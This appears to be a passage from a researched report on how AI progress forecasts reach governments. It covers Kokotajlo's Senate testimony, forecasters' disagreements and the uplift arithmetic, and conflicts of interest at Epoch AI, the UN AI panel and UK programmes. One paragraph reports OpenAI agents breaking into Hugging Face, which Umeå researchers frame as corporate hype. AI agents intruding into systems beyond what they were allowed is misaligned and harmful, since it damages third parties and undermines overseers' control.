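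The talk also did not mention that the three forecasters' dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The forecasters explained this in August. They admitted that they had been unclear about it before, and that some of them had assumed one thing while their published materials implied the other. Kokotajlo then asked the senators for the kind of intervention that his forecast assumes will not happen, which was to have AI companies cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from about a half to, for example, a tenth.

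Senators deciding on this proposal needed one date without the cut and one with it. The project could probably have supplied both, because its August model simulates the training of the leading AI system partly so forecasters can estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power.

The senators did not hear how much Kokotajlo's closest colleagues disagreed with him. In August, Lifland and colleagues published three separate forecasts for Automated Coder, all assuming no deliberate slowdown.

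| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Automated research should come after automated coding, so both colleagues presumably gave automated research less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo did say "I personally", but a senator had no reason to guess that his colleagues' forecasts differed this much from his. More urgently, the table shows that on the day he spoke, his latest published figures gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding at a leading company within about three months.

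Readers can also test the assumptions in the August post. Its simplest method starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If the uplift is now *u*, the Automated Coder milestone requires an uplift of *U*, and the gain above normal speed doubles every *d* months, then the milestone is *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months away. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 now, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. His overall median is earlier partly because the project's full model allows the doubling to speed up.

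The present uplift, or how much AI helps programmers today, is the weakest input. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, though employees there probably overestimate it. With the other values unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Forecasters therefore disagree by well over a year because nobody has settled the present uplift.

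Lifland and colleagues also acknowledged that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland looked at the simple model's results before setting his own values. Actuaries and weather forecasters have no rule requiring this admission, and it would be good to add one.

On 10 November, six weeks after the hearing, the project changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, if nobody substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August model,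 the most aggressive of the three, had given that less than a 4% chance.

The new forecast builds on an uncertain number. The 1.7 can be reproduced by raising METR's factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, the share of the acceleration that METR guessed was due to AI. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range. The lower figure would have been much closer to the August model's prediction. The project quoted METR's range at the top of its post and warned of possible modelling errors, so a careful reader could see the uncertainty. But the post's title announces without qualification that the "intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 after all.

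Unlike an American actuary, Kokotajlo had no duty to tell the subcommittee that his earlier forecast no longer held.

### The testimony under three sets of rules

Each version below restates "about 50% chance by end of 2028" under one profession's rules. The wording is invented, but the figures are ones Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published by the day of the hearing. Each version would take about a minute to read aloud.

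An actuary's version would concentrate on responsibility, assumptions and changes:

> I prepared this estimate for this subcommittee from evidence up to August 2026, and I am responsible for it. I estimate a 50% chance that, by the end of 2028, a leading AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. I assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. I also assume that AI now doubles the speed of programmers at the leading companies, and that this gain doubles every five months. Both assumptions are mine. If AI speeds programmers up by only 1.2 times, my simplest method gives a date one year later for automated coding, an earlier step. Having added two new methods, I now expect that step in November 2027. This replaces my April estimate of mid-2028. I am asking Congress to slow this research. My financial interests are BLANK.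 I meet the qualification standards of BLANK.

Kokotajlo could fill in his financial interests himself, but nobody could fill in the qualification standards because no organisation sets them for AI forecasters. The version contains no range because the American standard would not require one.

A weather service would give probabilities for several dates, explain where its methods agree, and rely on its record:

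> There is a 50% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028, if nobody deliberately slows it down. Automated coding will probably come first. It has a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Agencies that need a long time to prepare should plan for January 2027. Three methods, based on test results, programmers' speed and company revenue, gave similar dates. Progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in my 2025 scenario. The normal frequency of such an event is BLANK. When I have given a 50% chance to comparable events, they have happened BLANK% of the time. We will know AI research has been automated when BLANK.

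Nobody could fill in any of these three blanks today. AI has never automated a whole field of research, so there is no past frequency to report. Kokotajlo's scores for the *AI 2027* scenario measure the pace of progress, not how often his 50% forecasts come true. The last blank is difficult because the milestone depends on what a company would prefer in a choice that no company has to make. A forecaster could fill it by choosing an observable target, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, but that would be a different forecast.

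An intelligence analyst would separate likelihood from confidence and add disagreements and warning signs:

> There is a roughly even chance, about 50%, that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows it down. I have low confidence in this judgement because it extrapolates from a short trend, and some of the evidence comes from AI companies' employees, who probably overstate how much AI helps them. My two co-forecasters expect automated coding, an earlier step, one to two years later than I do. My judgement has not changed since August. I would expect automated research sooner if measurements showed that AI was already speeding up overall progress much more than we thought, and later if programmers stopped getting faster. If AI research is automated, the companies' own staff will depend on explanations from AI to understand their research.

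This version fills in every blank. Kokotajlo published no confidence level, but the August post described the forecasters as "still very uncertain", and "low" is the closest American term. Everything else comes from his talk or from figures that were already public. On 5 November METR published a measurement of the kind described in the warning sign. A senator who had heard this version would have known, before the project announced its new forecast, that the date was likely to move and in which direction.

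## Conflicts of interest among those who forecast AI for governments

Kokotajlo named his past and present employers when he testified, but he did not tell the senators whether he owned shares in an AI company. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. In June 2024, *The New York Times* reported that he expected the refusal to cost him about $1.7 million in shares, most of his wealth. By then, OpenAI had promised not to take back former employees' shares. The senators therefore couldn't tell whether he had lost his shares or still owned part of a company whose value depends on how fast AI advances. His refusal is good evidence of sincerity, but any shares he kept would still be an interest to declare.

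### What forecasters stand to gain

Staff at AI companies often own shares, and a forecast of rapid progress can raise the share price. The companies also publish forecasts while they raise money, as Anthropic did in its November 2026 share filing.

People who advise governments can acquire a similar stake. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, accepted a lobbying role with Anthropic but intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter to the government, the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest".

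Research grants give forecasters a less direct stake. The UK's Alignment Project had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026, and funded 60 projects. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes how Yoshua Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit he founded, and also sat on the programme's advisory board. The grant of up to £697,756 goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. But governments are more likely to pay for safety research when they think AI is dangerous, so anyone who runs a safety nonprofit has some reason to sound worried.

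Outside evaluators depend on companies for data, as METR did for its redacted assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may lose that access. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public, which suggests that this pressure has not silenced it.

Forecasters, including sceptics, also have reputations to protect. The AI Futures Project owes much of its fame to its scenario *AI 2027*, so it had a reason to welcome METR's evidence when the group moved its forecast back to 2027 in November. Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, and they would lose standing if it turned out not to be.

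Forecasters who invest based on their own predictions can profit even if those predictions turn out to be wrong. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He then founded an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. Such investments can encourage accuracy, because forecasters risk losing money if they are wrong. But share prices can rise as soon as other investors believe a forecast of rapid progress, which lets the forecaster sell at a profit years before the predicted date.

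### Alarm and reassurance

People with a stake in AI may gain from frightening officials or from calming them. In September 2026 Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Scientists with no stake in AI might say the same, but Barral's employer benefits if governments worry less. The article against hasty AI regulation whose authors did not disclose their industry ties had a similar message.

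Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), three researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, discuss the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that companies use startling stories about their agents to "hype the models", because a company whose AI seems uncontrollable also seems to have built something powerful. Such stories can also shift the blame from the company that skimped on security to the AI system. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) similarly objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it.

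The best-known version of the charge is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets the government to regulate in the industry's interest. Large companies can afford safety rules with high fixed costs more easily than startups can. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks repeated the accusation after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new federal legislation in November 2026, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

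Amodei answered the first accusation within a week. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 partly because its strictest duties spare smaller companies. This is a good answer about small startups but a weaker one about large rivals that are slightly behind. Amodei's November plan, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would slow Anthropic too, but a company near the front loses less from a general slowdown than the companies behind it do.

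Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Their support could mean that rivals with access to different evidence share the same fear, or that the leading companies all like rules that protect their lead. Sacks has interests as well. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI, and his spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

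These motives don't make a forecast false, but an official can use them to decide what to check, such as whether the forecaster's proposal would put the forecaster at any disadvantage and whether people with the opposite interest accept the same evidence.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Readers can't account for a conflict of interest that nobody has disclosed. Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath test in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had supported the test's creation, according to Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding From OpenAI*.

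In the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor for Epoch AI complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was funding FrontierMath. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that "we made a mistake". He said the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier (Fortune 2025). Epoch AI also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train AI on them.

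Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But in December 2024, a reader comparing o3 with its rivals could not have known that OpenAI had seen much of the test. FrontierMath has since become a basis for AI forecasts, including the one given to governments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even a forecaster with no conflict of interest may therefore rely on a measurement whose sponsor has a stake in the results.

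Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that even its December announcement had left out OpenAI's rights to the data. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to tell the public without being asked. It could keep this promise only by refusing contracts that forbid it to disclose the sponsor.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it accepts free use of the models, and a company can still refuse it access. Epoch AI, by contrast, lets companies pay for a test as long as readers know. Epoch AI's rule suits work that outsiders can repeat, but METR's is safer where the company controls the evidence.

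### The UN panel's independence

In 2025, diplomats negotiated the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The third revision, from June, required them to disclose conflicts of interest but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". This made the duty stronger but left candidates to decide whether a merely apparent conflict counted.

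The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted as resolution 79/325 on 26 August, requires candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep disclosing them. The resolution doesn't specify who reviews the disclosures, what happens when a reviewer finds a conflict, or whether the disclosures are public. Diplomats had evidently considered publicity, because the same resolution calls for voluntary donations to the panel to be made public.

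Governments adopted a vague text for the UN's AI panel because they couldn't agree on detailed principles, according to Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the IPCC, by contrast, a meeting of all member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest. Oweke also reports that governments widely agreed on keeping the panel independent of big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main job at a big technology company in the United States. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identified two of them, Barral and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, when the UN announced the list.

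Some suspected conflicts involve governments. Ukraine abstained from the UN General Assembly's vote on the members of its AI panel because it believed that the expert Russia had nominated helped manage a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026, and Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), a group from Umeå, responded within days in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They noted that the report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth) but did not include the amounts, any conditions, or any member's declaration of interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". They also pointed out that the panel criticises companies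 for assessing their own safety but relies heavily on the companies' data for its claims about what AI can do.

The group asked for five changes:

- The panel should publish how it weighs evidence, chooses priorities and decides when members disagree.
- It should publish records of its deliberations and its replies to expert comments.
- It should present competing views openly and use calibrated language for the strength of the evidence.
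- It should publish every member's declaration and all funding terms, and have a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on stepping aside.
- Governments should pool their donations, so that no donor's money maps onto a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the UN office that supports it.

Tucker and colleagues also declared their interests. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the critique has received money from the Omidyar Network.

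On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing. The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*.

The UN's *FAQ* on the panel, which predates the article, states that members must disclose every interest that could create a conflict and that this helps keep their advice impartial, but it doesn't identify any conflicts. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists affiliations, such as Bengio's posts at LawZero and the research institute Mila, but no declarations. Kahl, who writes a newsletter on governance, gave a fuller account in November, writing that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including that a member would step aside.

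If that is right, the UN already expected some panel members to have conflicts of interest, so it conceded little by acknowledging them. A conflict also doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding to please a donor. But readers still can't find out which members have which interests, or whether anyone has ever stepped aside. In October, Tucker and colleagues again complained of the panel's "structural opacity".

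The UN has a better answer on its AI panel's independence from governments. According to its FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the findings do not need UN approval. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. However, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, a job that Oweke reports governments had been unwilling to give it.

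### Who should see the declarations

The Umeå group compared three international bodies that collect declarations of interest from their experts. Two of them are the European Medicines Agency, which advises on which drugs Europeans may buy, and the World Health Organization (WHO), which convenes experts on health policy.

| Body | Who sees the interests | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
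| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database of individual forms | Outsiders can notice an omission | Some experts may refuse to publish their finances |
| WHO | Readers and participants, before meetings and in reports | The information arrives with the advice | Someone who later reads only a summary may miss it |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | Experts can be frank | Readers have to trust the committee |

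Tucker and colleagues favour the European Medicines Agency's approach for AI. They have a good case, because AI forecasts are repeated from one document to another and an official may need to look up an interest months later. A public form need not give exact sums. An entry such as "Owns shares in OpenAI worth more than $100,000" would be enough for a ministry.

The IPCC's definition of a conflict would also fit AI badly, because it covers only current interests. People often move between AI companies, governments and research groups, so a forecaster's next job may matter as much as their current one. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) makes a sensible distinction between conflicts and bias. A conflict exists only if someone could make "a direct and material gain" from what an IPCC report concludes. Sincerely holding a strong view is not a conflict, and the IPCC deals with such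 biases by choosing authors with different views. Under this distinction, the reputations of Kokotajlo and Narayanan would count as possible bias.

The European Union bars anyone who works for an AI provider, or has a contract with one, from the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. That rule would presumably have excluded the UN panel's four members from technology companies. Under the implementing regulation (EU, 2025), members must also declare relevant circumstances of close relatives and update their declarations whenever something changes. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warns that these rules may not be enough, because AI companies also fund academics and think tanks. But excluding everyone with such a link could leave few people who understand the most advanced systems.

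The *International AI Safety Report* began with a much lighter rule. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the principles for the first edition, includes the principle that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". Its procedures include no form for declaring interests, nobody to review them and no rule on stepping aside. The chair makes the final decisions on the content and the choice of writers. The UK government stated that there was "no industry or government influence" over the content of that edition. The 2026 edition lists the writers' affiliations, which wouldn't reveal shares or consulting work.

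### Stepping aside and separating roles

Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves readers to correct for it, and experiments suggest that they do this badly. Institutions can reduce the need for correction by having experts recuse themselves. On a drug committee, an expert who owns shares in one manufacturer can leave the room when the committee discusses that company's drug. Recusal is harder in AI forecasting because a forecast of AI progress affects every AI company at once, so a member from Google would have to sit out the entire chapter on it.

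A panel could let members with a conflict of interest give evidence and answer questions, while the other members choose the wording and the probabilities. The panel would then have the benefit of company researchers' knowledge without giving them a vote. American actuaries have a stricter rule for the worst cases. Precept 7 requires an actuary who can't be fair to decline the work.

Britain's Alignment Project has separated some of these roles. When a member of the House of Lords asked about Bengio's position in October 2026, the government replied that the advisory board does not help choose which projects receive money. It did not say what interests the board's members had declared or who had stepped aside, which the member had also asked. The government published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so it is unclear whether members helped set the priorities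 beforehand. Kahl presents these as questions for the institution and makes no allegation against Bengio.

The British government awarded Mila, which Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition to employ researchers for the safety report he chaired. The government prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When asked to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law only obliges the government to confirm that one exists. Officials in the other countries that use the report therefore can't check how Britain handled any conflicts of interest.
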